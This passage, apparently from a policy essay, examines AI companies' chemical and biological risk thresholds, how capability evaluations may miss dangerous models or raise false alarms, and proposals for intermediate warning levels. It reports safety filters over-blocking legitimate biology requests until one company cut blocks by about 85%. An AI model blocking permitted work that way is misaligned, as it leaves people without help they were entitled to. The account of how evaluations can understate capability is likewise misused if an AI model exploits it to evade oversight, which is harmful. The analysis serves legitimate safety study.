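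The framework counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm, and Righetti concludes that the main scenario would meet that definition. But the definitions may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

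Anthropic also has two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 means significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Largely the same group accounts for most of the increase in Righetti's model. In September, Anthropic described CB-2 as functionally replacing rare expert talent, which it regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

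Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce experts. A definition built around one bottleneck is easier to test, but if AI opened a route that needed fewer such experts, a model could increase the risk without meeting the definition.

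Anthropic has placed several 2026 models between the two levels. In June, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. It reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July. In September, it judged with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as reaching CB-1. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

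Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence for the last decision. Experts worked on research tasks for up to 16 hours with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours per working day, that is more than a sevenfold speed-up. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The speed-up is uplift on new tasks, which can greatly exceed the value of the result.

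Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. The question is fair because, without a number set beforehand, a company can decide what counts as enough after seeing the results.

### One weakness against end-to-end proof

Thresholds that describe a finished weapon favour the conclusion that a model has not crossed them, even when everyone involved is acting in good faith. A company can reach that conclusion by pointing to one step where AI still performs badly or where evidence is missing. To conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, the company needs evidence that AI can help with nearly the whole process, and nobody can ethically run the full test.

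Suppose a threshold requires adequate help with ten steps, and each step has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. An AI model that helps with all ten would pass every test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the company would miss the danger about two times in three. A model that helps with only nine would pass all ten tests, causing a false alarm, about 4% of the time.

A remaining weakness in an AI is also less reassuring than it looks, because the user may be able to make up for it. If the AI is poor at judging which ideas are promising, that could stop a novice but barely slow down an expert. The weakness lowers the risk only to the extent that the people likely to attempt a harmful project share it.

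Companies have partly compensated by acting before the evidence was clear. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level. OpenAI similarly paused some training in August when its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached it. Anthropic's current policy also relies less on a simple yes or no and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, another summary of the Mythos Preview assessment. That flexibility helps when the evidence is mixed, but it gives outsiders even less to check a decision against.

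### Intermediate warning levels

One proposal is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would be based on something a company can measure at a particular bottleneck, such as how long people take to complete a step or how often an expert has to correct the AI. The company would commit in advance to what it would do when a model reached a level, and would have to explain any decision not to act. Levels based on success rates should use ratios as well as percentage points, because percentage points are a poor guide to how much a step contributes to overall success when every step must work.

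There are good reasons not to act on step results alone. Ho and Berg examined the biological tests that eight AI companies had reported by mid-2025. They concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. Question-and-answer tests leave out much of what makes real projects hard, and written trials don't test physical skill or access to a laboratory. Models had also reached near-perfect scores on most of the public tests, so those tests could no longer show whether one worrying model was worse than another.

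Even a numerical trigger can be badly chosen. In the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's triggers for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale went above 100%. The actual uplift was 2.53-fold, or a score of about 63%, so a mostly complete plan still fell far below the trigger. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions, because the tests suggested that serious help was plausible and could not rule it out.

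Acting on any single result would also cause frequent false alarms. If each of ten step tests has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't there, a harmless model will trigger a warning 40% of the time. Requiring three improved steps cuts this to about 1%. If each test detects a real improvement 90% of the time, a model that helps with four steps would still trigger the warning about 96% of the time. These figures assume that errors in the tests are independent. If the same unrepresentative participants take all ten, several tests could be wrong together, so a real scheme would need some independent trials.

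False alarms can block legitimate work because the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on snake venom. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because too many of them were legitimate, but still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology.

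The response to a warning should therefore start small. If AI improved people's results on three steps, that might justify closer monitoring and a new trial of people doing those steps in sequence. Stronger restrictions could follow if the trial found that more people finished with AI, or if it could not rule out a large increase. Restrictions can also differ between users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms, one with strong biology safeguards for the general public and one with fewer for organisations that apply for access. Righetti's scenario assumes no safeguards. If safeguards kept nine in ten of the people who would misuse AI from getting its help, the central values would give a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.26%, compared with 1.14% without safeguards and 0.16% without AI.
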